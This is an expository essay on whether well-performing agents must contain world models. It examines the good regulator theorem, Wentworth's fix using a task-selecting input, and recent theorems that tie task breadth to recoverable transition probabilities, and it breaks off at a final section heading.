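# Task breadth as the premise that makes world models necessary for competent agents

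## The claim that good control requires a world model, and the appeal to task breadth

In control theory and artificial intelligence, a world model is information about an environment that is good enough to predict what will happen there when an agent acts. Engineers often build agents around such models because prediction helps with planning. Since 1970, a number of theorists have made the stronger claim that an agent that controls its environment well must contain a model of it, whether or not anyone put one there. However, many simple devices control things well and seem to contain hardly any model. One reply is that the theorems apply only to agents that can handle many different tasks, and that this variety makes a model necessary.

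A thermostat holds a living room at 20 degrees by switching the heater on when the reading drops below 20 and off when it rises above. It needs a thermometer and a switch wired to respond in the right direction, but no information about how fast the room warms or how an open window affects it. If someone opens the window, the reading falls sooner and the heater comes on sooner, so the same rule still works.

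By contrast, a household robot that must carry out any instruction may be asked to fetch the blue cup, to air the bedroom without letting the cat out, or to take a tray of glasses upstairs by whichever staircase makes breakage less likely. It can do the last task well only if its choice depends on how likely it is to stumble on each staircase. Because the next instruction could be anything, almost any fact about what its actions do in the house might matter.

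The same terms describe both machines. A state is a description of the environment at one moment. For the thermostat, the room's temperature is roughly enough, while the robot's state includes where the cup is and which doors are shut. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning on the heater or pushing a door. A transition probability, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ next, such as the chance that one push opens the bedroom door. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it has observed. The thermostat has one policy, while the robot has one for each goal because it is a goal-conditioned agent, meaning that it receives a goal and acts on it.

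Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, score an agent against the best that any policy could achieve rather than by its raw success rate, because some instructions are hard for any agent. They describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine, through a set sequence of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the best possible policy would do one or the other 80% of the time and the robot manages 60%, the robot's failure rate is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%.

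Only some goals require information about transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this precise with a small example. A corridor has five positions, and an agent in the middle can move left or right. A move left succeeds with probability $p_L$ and a move right with probability $p_R$; a failed move leaves the agent where it was. At either end, a successful step outward returns the agent to the middle.

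If the goal is to reach the middle eventually, from any starting point, heading for the middle is certain to work as long as neither probability is zero. The thermostat's job is like this. Some of the robot's instructions are more like a second goal, which is to reach one of the ends and then be in the middle on the very next step. An agent that always goes left achieves this with probability $p_L$, one that always goes right achieves it with probability $p_R$, and no policy does better than the larger of the two. If an agent reliably picks the better direction in whatever corridor it has trained in, anyone watching it can learn which probability is larger.

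### Four things that go by the name of having a model

An agent may keep a record of the current state, such as a thermometer reading or a robot's map of where the furniture stands. Much of the evidence for "world models" inside neural networks concerns such records. Researchers train a small predictor, called a probe, to recover facts about the environment from an agent's internal activations, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. But a record of where a cup stands does not include what will happen to the cup if the robot bumps the table. Richens and colleagues therefore reserve the term "world model" for an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the transition probabilities whose error $|\hat{P} - P|$ stays within a stated bound.

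Predicting what actions will do is also different from choosing among them. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the model descriptive and the planner normative. Separating them helps an engineer diagnose whether an agent failed because its predictions were wrong or because it searched badly with good ones. One model can serve many planners, and a model can exist without a planner. An agent that plans has both. It predicts what would follow from different actions and takes the action with the best predicted result.

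The recent theorems depend on the remaining possibility, which is that an observer may be able to extract predictions from an agent's policy even though no part of the agent is structured as a predictor. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses the word "implicit" for models whose predictive structure sits within the policy or the learned representations and which offer no function that one could run as a simulator. The corridor agent, for example, might consist of a table that pairs each goal with a direction, and an observer could still tell from the table which of $p_L$ and $p_R$ is larger.

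Richens and colleagues say that general agents "contain" world models, by which they mean that a world model can be extracted from the agent. They note that their result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, similarly ask how much information about the environment a good policy carries, leaving aside what form the information takes. So a giant lookup table could satisfy the theorems. This conclusion is weaker than "contains a world model" suggests, but it is not trivial, because if the extracted probabilities are accurate, anyone who has them can simulate the environment.

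Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term "world model" still "surprisingly ambiguous" in October 2026. Researchers apply it to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and even a plain policy can count as containing an implicit model. Some writers want a stricter standard. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires that a model can feed its own predictions back in to produce long trajectories, and that a person or system uses those predictions to make decisions. A video generator that nobody consults would not qualify by that standard, whereas *Agentic World Modeling* counts video models among its examples of world models without planners. According to *OpenWorldLib* (2026), many tasks that researchers label world-model research fit the standard formulas without serving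 the purpose of a world model.

A much more permissive use of "model" might include even the thermostat. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an agent regulates its environment successfully if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment and updating them consistently. The theorem doesn't require the agent to perform a variety of tasks. But it establishes only that such an interpretation is available, and the model in the interpretation can simply be the environment itself, which the observer supplies. Richens and colleagues object to attributions of this general type because one can assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, which reveals nothing about what the agent has learned. Requiring that information be recoverable from the agent is a more demanding standard, and a more useful one for deciding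 whether control requires a model.

### Helpful is not the same as necessary

Everyone in this debate agrees that models help. With a perfect model and unlimited computing time, an agent can predict the outcome of every available action and take the best. Classical results in control theory similarly show that an optimal controller *can* work from a model, or from a running estimate of whatever it cannot observe, but they do not show that it has to, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. There may be good agents built some other way, and the thermostat looks like one.

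Closing the gap requires an inference from an agent's good performance to its internal structure or information. In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), called results of this kind selection theorems. They don't have to mention evolution or training. If every agent that performs well has some feature, then any process that keeps those agents, whether natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit, will end up with agents that have the feature. Wentworth's examples of existing selection theorems include the good regulator theorem, Conant and Ashby's 1970 result that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. He hoped better theorems would answer questions such as "does the agent have a world model?"

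Much depends on what "does well" means here. A process that selects agents for holding a room at 20 degrees can only ensure that they have what that task requires. Nayebi notes that his own theorems, and all others of this type, cannot show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

The best-known case against internal models came from robotics. Early mobile robots such as Shakey built a map of their surroundings and planned a path inside it, and they were very slow. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) had his robots consult their sensors continuously instead, on the principle that "The world is its own best model". He held that complete internal models are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of his work, quotes his reply to critics, in which he allowed partial models.

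Brooks and the selection theorems disagree less than expected. He argued against explicit, complete models and the planners that use them. The theorems are about information that someone could extract from an agent's behaviour, and Harwood and colleagues note that his argument leaves open the possibility that successful robots have implicit models. A robot with no map and no planner could meet all of Brooks's criteria and still have a policy that encodes a good deal about the building it moves around in. A successful agent would be a problem for the theorems if almost no information could be recovered from its policy.

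### The argument from breadth

Such agents seem to exist, and the thermostat is the standard one. The defence of the theorems goes as follows.

1. The theorems that validly derive a world model from good performance derive it only from good performance across a rich set of tasks.
2. A narrow agent does well at one task and lacks this wider competence.
3. So a narrow agent that succeeds with a weak model, or with none, is not a counterexample to those theorems.

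The logic of the last step is sound. A counterexample to "every agent with broad competence has a model" must be an agent that has broad competence but no model, and the thermostat lacks broad competence. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 1, which is a claim about the literature. One sound proof that a single ordinary task requires a full model would refute step 1.

Step 1 is well supported. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent keeps its failure rate below some limit on a "sufficiently diverse" set of goals, and Nayebi assumes a low average failure rate over a whole family of prediction tasks. The good regulator theorem looks like an exception because it concerns one task, but Richens and colleagues object that the "model" it yields may be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

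The thermostat example makes Step 2 look clearer than it is. A robot vacuum cleaner has one job but may have to do it in thousands of homes with different floors, furniture and pets, so it is unclear whether it counts as a narrow agent. Zhu uses separate symbols for environments and tasks, and an agent may face great variety in one and none in the other. Without a definition of which variety counts and a way to measure it, we can't tell which agents the argument exempts from needing a world model.

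The defence protects the theorems, but it also gives up the slogan that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. The restricted theorems don't establish whether a successful narrow agent contains a model, so it may contain a rich one or almost none.

Having many goals is not enough to make a world model necessary. A thermostat with a dial is a goal-conditioned agent with as many goals as there are marks on the dial. The same rule works for all of them (heat when the reading is below the mark), and the thermostat needs no more information about the room than one with a single fixed setting. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every myopic goal, meaning every goal settled by the very next state, and still have a policy that implies no informative bound on the transition probabilities. Perhaps the goals need to take several steps, or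 a few of them need to depend on the right probabilities. Cifuentes extracts a world model from an agent that is competent at a far smaller set of goals than the original theorem covers, which also suggests that "many" is a poor description of what the proofs require.

The other question is whether the theorem is still worth having with this restriction. It might not be if the premise requires more competence than any actual agent has, or if the premise already contains the conclusion. In Nayebi's proofs, the tasks are in effect bets on what the environment will do, so it is not very surprising that an agent that reliably wins them carries information about the environment. The result would be much more interesting if ordinary competence were enough, such as that of a household robot, whose errands nobody chooses in order to measure transition probabilities.

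## What the good regulator theorem proves about a single task

The oldest theorem in this literature appears to defeat the argument from breadth. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator with one job and concluded that it needs a model to succeed. They thought this result would let someone designing a regulator for airport traffic begin by modelling the airport without worrying that the effort might be wasted. They also thought it would give the study of the brain a theoretical foundation, because a brain regulates its owner's survival and so must model its environment.

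People still cite the theorem for the claim in its title, though the proof supports much less. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists examples, including psychologists who use the theorem to argue that brains need models that can simulate possible futures, and a guide for robotics students that cites it as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem has anything to do with consciousness but accepts that regulation requires internal models, and counts the thermostat as having one.

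### What Conant and Ashby assumed and proved

In the good regulator theorem, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator takes an action $R$, and the two determine an outcome $Z = \psi(R, S)$, where $\psi$ is a given deterministic function. The states occur with fixed probabilities $p(S)$. A regulator is a policy $p(R \mid S)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state, so its action can depend on the exact state.

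Conant and Ashby begin with a natural account of success. Some outcomes are good, and a good regulator keeps the outcome among them whatever happens, like a hunter who hits the pheasant whatever its angle and the wind. For the proof, however, they switch to a different criterion, which is that the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

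$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. Conant and Ashby liked this measure because it works even for outcomes that can be sorted into kinds but not placed on a scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

Suppose the system is the weather outside a wine cellar, the regulator can keep the cellar door shut or open, and the outcome is the temperature inside. Each season has probability 1/4.

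| Season | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 12 °C | 4 °C |
| Spring | 12 °C | 12 °C |
| Summer | 12 °C | 20 °C |
| Autumn | 12 °C | 12 °C |

A regulator that always leaves the door open gets 4, 12 and 20 degrees with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the temperature has 1.5 bits of entropy. One that tosses a coin every season to decide whether to open the door gets 12 degrees three quarters of the time, and the entropy falls to about 1.06 bits. One that keeps the door shut all year gets the same temperature every season, so the entropy is 0 bits.

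Most of the proof is a lemma that in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes took an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. One of those outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. If the regulator shifted some probability towards the action that produces that outcome, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall, so the regulator can't have been optimal. The coin-tosser in the cellar breaks this rule in winter. If it stopped tossing in winter and kept the door shut, the probability of 12 degrees would rise from 3/4 to 7/8 and the entropy would fall from 1.06 bits to 0.54.

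The lemma still allows randomness that doesn't affect the outcome. Both actions give 12 degrees in spring, so a regulator could choose between them by coin toss and the outcome would still have zero entropy. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. To remove it, they pick one of the equivalent actions and have the regulator always take it in that state. The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$, and the theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator has this form. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping".

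Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators may do equally well without being functions of the state, but dismiss them as needlessly complex, so their theorem is narrower than a claim about every good regulator. Thobani replies that the proof shows only that if a good regulator exists, then *some* good regulator is a function of the state. He also doubts that the noise-free version is always the simplest in practice, since building a device without noise may take more work.

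### A shut door that counts as a model

The regulator that keeps the cellar door shut all year satisfies the theorem. The door's position is a constant function of the season, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the door is a model of the seasons. But nobody could look at the door and learn what season it is, or what would happen if someone opened it. In a similar example from Thobani, a golfer putts on ground that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator, and its angle is a constant function of where the hole is. For this reason, Richens and colleagues do not treat a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

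In other tasks the action reveals the state completely. For example, a machine that sorts letters for four equally common towns must drop each letter into the bin with its town's number. It sorts every letter correctly only if $R = S$, so the action carries all 2 bits of information about the state. Wentworth objected that this isn't much of a model either, because the regulator receives the state as input and passes it on unchanged.

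A "model" in the theorem's sense can therefore contain anything from no information about the state to all of it. Even the sorting machine has only a record of the current state. Its action doesn't indicate what would happen to a letter in the wrong bin, so the theorem doesn't show that a good regulator must have a world model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that "model" has many definitions. They remarked that by adjusting the definition, "one could make practically any assertion one likes (such as that in our title)" true, but they believed theirs was worth singling out.

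A separate problem is that the entropy criterion favors consistent outcomes even when they are bad. If the cellar reached 14 degrees in summer even with the door shut, the shut-door policy would have an entropy of 0.81 bits. Running a faulty heater that held the cellar at 45 degrees all year would have zero entropy, so the heater would count as the "good" regulator even though it would ruin the wine. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* borrows a similar example from an earlier primer by Scholten, in which a thermostat reliably brings a living room to 350 °F.

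Thobani offers a charitable reading of Conant and Ashby. Staying inside a narrow acceptable range usually requires low entropy, and they may have thought that confining the outcome was the hard part and that where to confine it was a matter of choice. This reasoning works when the regulator can hit its target every time, because an outcome that is certain has zero entropy, whatever it is. When perfect control is impossible, as in the cellar with the warm summer, the policy that hits the target most often may not be the one with the lowest entropy.

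### Nothing in the proof varies the goal

The probabilities of the states, the function $\psi$ and the criterion of success are fixed throughout the proof. Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities to drift slowly, in which case the best mapping from states to actions drifts too. But this changes only how often the regulator encounters each state, not its task.

Suppose the owner of the original cellar could also ask for the lowest or highest possible temperature. When asked for cold, a good regulator would open the door in winter and shut it in summer, and when asked for warmth, it would do the reverse. Anyone watching could work out that opening the door cools the cellar in winter and warms it in summer, which is information about $\psi$. They could learn neither fact from a regulator that keeps the door shut to hold the temperature steady. Wentworth's later repair of the theorem adds this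 kind of variety in goals by giving the regulator a second input that decides the task.

Conant and Ashby's theorem needs only one task, but it doesn't derive a world model, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that valid derivations of a world model assume a rich set of tasks.

### Criticism and Harwood's generalisation

The paper was hard to criticise for a long time, partly because it is hard to read. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on it in 2016. He complained that it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly stated its hypotheses and conclusion, so he stated his own guess at the essential result. Wentworth worked through the proof and said the paper had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) is more respectful of the idea and takes inspiration from it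 for its own definition of a model, but finds that the theorem depends on premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Two of those premises are that the regulator sees the full state and that the state and action together determine the outcome. Harwood drops both in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. His regulator sees only an observation $X$, which may leave the state uncertain. For example, the state might be a string of ten bits, and the regulator might see only the first five. The outcome may also be partly random even given the state and action.

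Harwood proves that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy and no needless randomness chooses its action as a function of the posterior $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the possible states given the observation. If two barometer readings give the same probability for every state, including a 30% chance of frost, the regulator must respond to both in the same way. It behaves as though it worked out the posterior and then acted on that alone.

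The difficulty in proving this is that entropy can't be minimised separately for each observation. If a regulator always produces 4 degrees after one reading and always 20 degrees after another, equally common reading, the outcome has no entropy given either reading but 1 bit overall. Wentworth had already proved the corresponding result for a regulator that maximises expected utility, which can find the best action for each observation in isolation, but he wasn't sure whether the result would also hold for entropy. Harwood holds the rest of the policy constant and looks at a single observation where the regulator randomises between two actions. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distributions that the two pure choices would give. A mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than at least one of them, so committing to one of the actions would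 lower the entropy unless both give the same distribution.

This makes the theorem much more realistic, but its notion of a model is still weak. The regulator must respond the same way to observations that lead to the same posterior, but it may also respond the same way to observations that lead to different posteriors. A constant policy still qualifies, as Harwood points out. He also stresses that the result is about the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. Even if the regulator did contain a posterior over states, that posterior would concern only the current state.

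Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, also considers the original theorem too limited, and replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce a given record. A regulator is good if the record of outcomes has a shorter description with the regulator than without it. Ruffini proves that a larger reduction more strongly favours pairs of world and regulator that have a lot of information in common. This result needs only a single episode, but it doesn't contradict the breadth argument, because it favours such pairs without guaranteeing them. For example, a door that stays shut may greatly simplify a cellar's temperature record, but it can't have much information in common with anything, because a complete description of its behaviour is so short.

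### Whether the theorem covers a thermostat

Readers of Harwood's two posts disagreed about whether the theorem applies to any real control system. In the comments on the first post, Richard Kennaway objected to using a thermostat as the standard illustration. The theorem's regulator responds to the disturbance $S$, such as the weather. A room thermostat instead measures the room's temperature, the outcome $Z$, and compares it with a setting. Kennaway argued that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to thermostats or to any other control system, because in his view they all sense the variable they control.

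Harwood replied that one can divide time into steps, so that the temperature at one step influences the heater, which influences the temperature at the next. Kennaway didn't think this helped, since a thermostat operates in continuous time and cause and effect still form a loop. Another commenter thought steps were harmless because heat takes a minute or more to reach the sensor, and suggested that a more demanding task would favor a controller that predicts. Kennaway answered that precision temperature controllers sense only the temperature and have no apparent model. They use a standard rule that adjusts the heating according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The other side pointed out that such controllers often work well but aren't optimal in general, and the theorem is about optimal regulators.

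Some machines act without measuring their results, such as a dishwasher running through its cycle or a robot that estimates its position by counting wheel turns. Kennaway argued that the robot controls only its estimate, which may drift from the robot's true position, and that control without feedback is almost a contradiction in terms.

Conant and Ashby anticipated part of this dispute by distinguishing regulators that respond to the causes of a disturbance from those that respond to errors. In their example, a cow's brain has a centre that generates heat once the blood has cooled, but normally the cow's skin detects cold air and its body reacts before the blood temperature falls. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error must always occur before the regulator can react. They wrote mainly about regulators that respond to causes, but held that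 the theorem covers both kinds.

Who is right doesn't matter much for the question of world models. Suppose we accept the division into steps and treat the thermometer reading as the state, the heater setting as the action and the temperature a few minutes later as the outcome. The theorem then implies at most that the heater setting should depend on the reading, which is obvious from the wiring. If Kennaway is right, the theorem implies nothing about the thermostat.

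### Interpreting any successful regulator as having a model

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci try to prove a version of the theorem that covers every regulator, including thermostats. They agree that the original theorem fails to show what its title claims, and they note that artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. They therefore redefine what it means to have a model. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as being a model if its behaviour mirrors the system's in simplified form. Virgo and colleagues instead say that a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment.

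An agent consists of a set of internal states, a rule that gives the action in each state, and a rule that gives the next internal state after each sensor reading. The environment also has states, which change in response to the agent's actions. An observer picks out a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state. For a thermostat, this might be every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there is a "regulating set", meaning a non-empty collection of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The definition doesn't need probabilities or entropy, and an agent that reliably produces bad outcomes doesn't count as a good regulator unless the observer has called those outcomes good.

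A thermostat with two internal states, on and off, controls a room that warms by one degree per time step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches on at 19 degrees or below, switches off at 21 or above, and otherwise stays as it is. Starting with the heater on at 19 degrees, the system cycles through (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20). These four combinations form a regulating set.

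To find the "beliefs", the observer lists the temperatures that accompany each internal state in the regulating set. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues require these beliefs to change consistently, which means that after each action and reading, the new beliefs must include every temperature still possible given the old beliefs, the action and the reading. They may also include temperatures that have been ruled out, because the agent is allowed to forget. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 21 degrees. The thermostat switches off and "believes" 20 or 21, which is less precise but still consistent because it includes 21.

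The theorem is that an agent regulates successfully, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the beliefs obtained in this way update consistently, are non-empty for at least one internal state, and always imply that the goal is met. The proof mostly translates conditions on the sets into conditions on the beliefs. The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently, and the regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when the agent always "believes" that the goal is met. The good set can also concern the agent's own condition, so the theorem covers an animal that regulates its body temperature, though the model is still of the animal's environment. The proof assumes that time moves in steps and that nothing happens by chance, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it to random environments.

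One task is enough for this theorem because the observer supplies everything else, including the rule for how the room warms and cools. Suppose we move the same thermostat to a draughty room that cools by two degrees per step. It now cycles through (on, 19), (on, 20) and (off, 21), and regulates just as well. The observer can therefore attribute to it a model in which rooms cool by two degrees, although the thermostat has not changed. Virgo and colleagues accept that an agent can be interpreted as having a model of any environment in which it would succeed, even if it has never been there. On this view, the thermostat has a model of every room in which it would work, so nobody could use it to find out how fast a particular room cools.

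Virgo and colleagues also accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "beliefs" can never change, yet the theorem still attributes to it a model of everything its environment does, however complicated. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, because the beliefs attributed to the detective would follow what the detective really knows about the case. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how "intertwined" an agent is with its environment, and they place many of the robots and simulated creatures of artificial life in between. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model, since a designer who needs a doorstop can make a wedge without building a model first.

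## Wentworth's repair, in which a second input decides the task

A doorstop can do without a model partly because its job never changes. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, asked what a regulator must keep track of when it doesn't yet know which job it will have to do. Wentworth's theorem is therefore about something the regulator stores, whereas Conant and Ashby's is about how a regulator's actions relate to the system.

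### Writing a note before the question arrives

Suppose a clerk looks at a card showing a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely. The clerk can write a note before handing the card back. Later, someone calls with a question about the card. The clerk answers from the note and wins a prize if the answer is right.

In Wentworth's set-up, the number on the card is the state of the system, $S$, and what the clerk sees is the early data, $X$. The note is a stored summary, $M$, which depends only on $X$. The caller's question is a later input, $Y$, which is unrelated to the number on the card. The clerk uses only $M$ and $Y$ to choose an action, $R$, which leads to an outcome, $Z$, with some utility. Each value of $Y$ determines a "game", meaning a rule $P(Z \mid R, S, Y)$ that gives the probability of each outcome for each action and state.

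The clerk sees the number clearly, but in general $X$ may leave $S$ uncertain. A smudged card might leave the clerk 70% sure of a 1 and 30% sure of a 4. Those percentages are the posterior $P(S \mid X)$, and the theorem is that the note must match it. Two observations lead to the same note if and only if they lead to the same posterior. This holds under four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, meaning those with the highest expected utility.
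2. Information arrives in two rounds, $X$ and then $Y$, and the regulator must carry whatever it needs from $X$ forward until $Y$ arrives.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator stores as little information as optimal play allows.
4. The set of games that $Y$ can choose is sufficiently rich.

"Sufficiently rich" has an exact meaning. Write $\pi^*(x, y)$ for the best way to play game $y$ after seeing $x$. The set of games is sufficiently rich if, for every pair of observations $x$ and $x'$,

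$$P(S \mid x) \neq P(S \mid x') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^*(x, y) \neq \pi^*(x', y) \text{ for at least one game } y.$$

So whenever two observations should leave the regulator with different beliefs about the system, there must be at least one game in which the difference changes what the regulator ought to do. The same game can do this for many pairs of observations.

### The proof in both directions

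Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal way to play. After seeing $x$, the regulator in effect commits to a strategy, a complete list of its responses to every possible $y$.

Suppose two observations lead to the same posterior. A strategy's expected utility depends on the observation only through the posterior, so the same strategy is best for both. A note that distinguished them would contain information that never affects any response. Since storage takes resources, the regulator leaves that information out and writes the same note for both.

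Suppose the posteriors differ. By the richness condition, there is a game that the regulator should play differently in the two cases. But by the time it learns which game it is playing, the note is all it has left of the early data. The notes must therefore differ, because otherwise the regulator would play the same way in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

The second half of the argument is very short because it follows almost directly from the richness condition, so a reader may suspect that the condition assumes the conclusion.

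Wentworth says the result still holds when several plays tie for best, though the proof takes more work. The richness condition must then be read more strictly, as requiring, for each pair of different posteriors, a game in which no single play is best under both. Otherwise, in every game, the regulator could choose a play that is best under both posteriors and would not need to distinguish them.

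### How many questions are enough

If callers only ever ask whether the number is odd or even, the clerk needs to write down only one bit. With that bit, the clerk can tell apart four of the six possible pairs of numbers, but not 1 from 3 or 2 from 4. If callers may also ask whether the number is above two, the clerk must distinguish those pairs as well. The note then needs two bits, which is enough to identify the number.

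For this card, two games are sufficiently rich, but a hundred rewordings of the odd-or-even question would not be, because none of them distinguishes 1 from 3.

The prepared answers in the note, such as "odd, not above two", identify the number on the card as 1, even though the clerk might object that the note contains no model of the card. Once the questions are rich enough, a list of prepared answers carries the same information as the posterior, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

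A single question can also satisfy the definition. If callers always ask for the number itself, each number has a different best answer, so the note again needs two bits. The clerk would then just be storing the answer, as the letter-sorting machine passes on the town's number. Variety of tasks is therefore one way to meet the richness condition, and the usual way when each task has only a few possible responses.

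Distinguishing probabilities requires more finely graded tasks. Suppose a gardener reads a barometer in the morning, and the reading implies either a 0.6 or a 0.7 chance of frost that night. In the evening the gardener must decide whether to cover a bed of plants worth £100, which frost would kill. Covering the bed is worthwhile for both readings if it costs £50, and for neither if it costs £80. The best decision depends on the reading only if the cost is between £60 and £70. At £65, the gardener should cover the bed if the chance of frost is 0.7 but not if it is 0.6.

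Covering the bed is in effect a bet on frost, and the note has to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 only if some bet has its break-even point between them. Nine well-placed break-even points would be enough if the barometer could imply only ten different probabilities, but no finite number would be enough if it could imply any probability. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a later post that extends Wentworth's theorem, proves that for any two different posteriors there is a game that separates them. A sufficiently rich set of games therefore exists in principle, but the choices a gardener faces on ordinary evenings may not form such a set.

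Nayebi uses break-even points to measure the probabilities an agent assigns to events. Bets at even odds show only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. He constructs two environments in which some of the probabilities differ but the best even-odds bet on every question is the same, so an observer couldn't tell which environment the agent is in even from a perfect record of such bets. He therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this with different lotteries.

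Take the case of ten lotteries whose chances of winning run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. An agent that puts the chance of frost at 0.6 prefers the bet to six of them, and one that puts it at 0.7 prefers the bet to seven. If the agent always chooses correctly, dividing the number of lotteries it turns down by ten gives its probability of frost to within 0.05. The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent makes mistakes. With an average failure rate of 1%, Nayebi's bound allows a typical error of 0.15, which is too large to tell 0.6 from 0.7.

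### Removing the conditions one at a time

Without a rich set of games, the note contains only the distinctions that the games test. The clerk who hears only the odd-or-even question stores one bit, and a regulator whose best action is always the same stores nothing. Nayebi proves a similar result for agents that bet on future observations. If their failure rate approaches zero and they store no more than they need, their memories distinguish exactly those histories that call for different confident bets. Two such agents facing the same tests must have the same memory apart from the labels, even if they are built differently.

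If the regulator has no reason to save storage, the note may contain far more than the posterior. Suppose $X$ is a record of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and $S$ is which kind of coin it is. The posterior depends only on the number of heads, which has 101 possible values, so a minimal note needs fewer than seven bits. But the regulator could keep the whole sequence of 100 tosses and still play optimally. The half of the proof about different posteriors still applies, so anyone could calculate the posterior from the note, but the regulator need not have done so in advance.

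Wentworth's third condition also gives optimal play absolute priority over saving space. The result can be quite different when space is strictly limited. A clerk with room for only one bit must choose between recording whether the number is odd or even and recording whether it is above two, and the better choice depends on which question comes up more often. *Natural Abstraction* relates this to a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. One summary is at least as useful as another for every set of payoffs only if someone could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling information. Neither of the clerk's one-bit notes can be turned into the other, so neither is best for every purpose. The post also gives an example in which the best summary with three possible messages has no information in common with the best summary with four. An agent with slightly more memory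 may therefore store entirely different facts rather than the same facts in more detail.

Without the delay, the regulator needs no note, because if the card stays on the desk, the clerk can look at it when the telephone rings. The strategy still reveals the posterior, since that part of the proof doesn't involve the note, and an observer who put every possible question to the clerk could work it out from the answers. But nothing inside the regulator has to match the posterior anymore. Brooks's robots were closer to this situation, since they kept consulting their sensors instead of relying on a stored map. A robot like that needs to remember only what it can't observe again when it has to act.

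Optimality is the least realistic condition, and small departures from it can matter. A gardener who treats chances of 0.6 and 0.7 alike, and never covers the £65 bed, loses an expected £5 on evenings when the chance is 0.7 and nothing on the others. If beds with that cost are rare, the average loss may be a few pence. So a gardener can do the job extremely well without a note that distinguishes the two chances.

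An agent fails more when it ignores larger differences. Suppose an event has a chance of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and an agent's memory is the same for both. If the agent bets on the event at even odds each time, it wins 80% of the time in one case and 20% in the other, whereas an agent that could tell the histories apart could win 80% in both. Measured against that 80%, its average failure rate is 37.5%, and Nayebi's theorem implies that no agent with this memory can do better. If such cases made up a tenth of the evaluation, they alone would add 3.75 percentage points to the agent's average failure rate.

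Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a comparable result for an agent that must work out from experience which of several environments it is in. For example, a delivery robot might reach an identical junction in two buildings, where it should turn left in one and right in the other. If the robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory on reaching the junction must usually differ between them. If its shortfall in each building is at most a tenth of what it would lose by always turning the wrong way, and both buildings are equally likely, someone who inspected its memory at the junction could identify the building at least 90% of the time. But if a lift at the junction served equally well in both buildings, the robot could take it and would not need to remember which building it was in.

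Neither of these results assumes a penalty for storing information. They show that memory must distinguish certain cases, but showing that memory merges all the others requires Wentworth's third condition.

### Features that change the prize but not the answer

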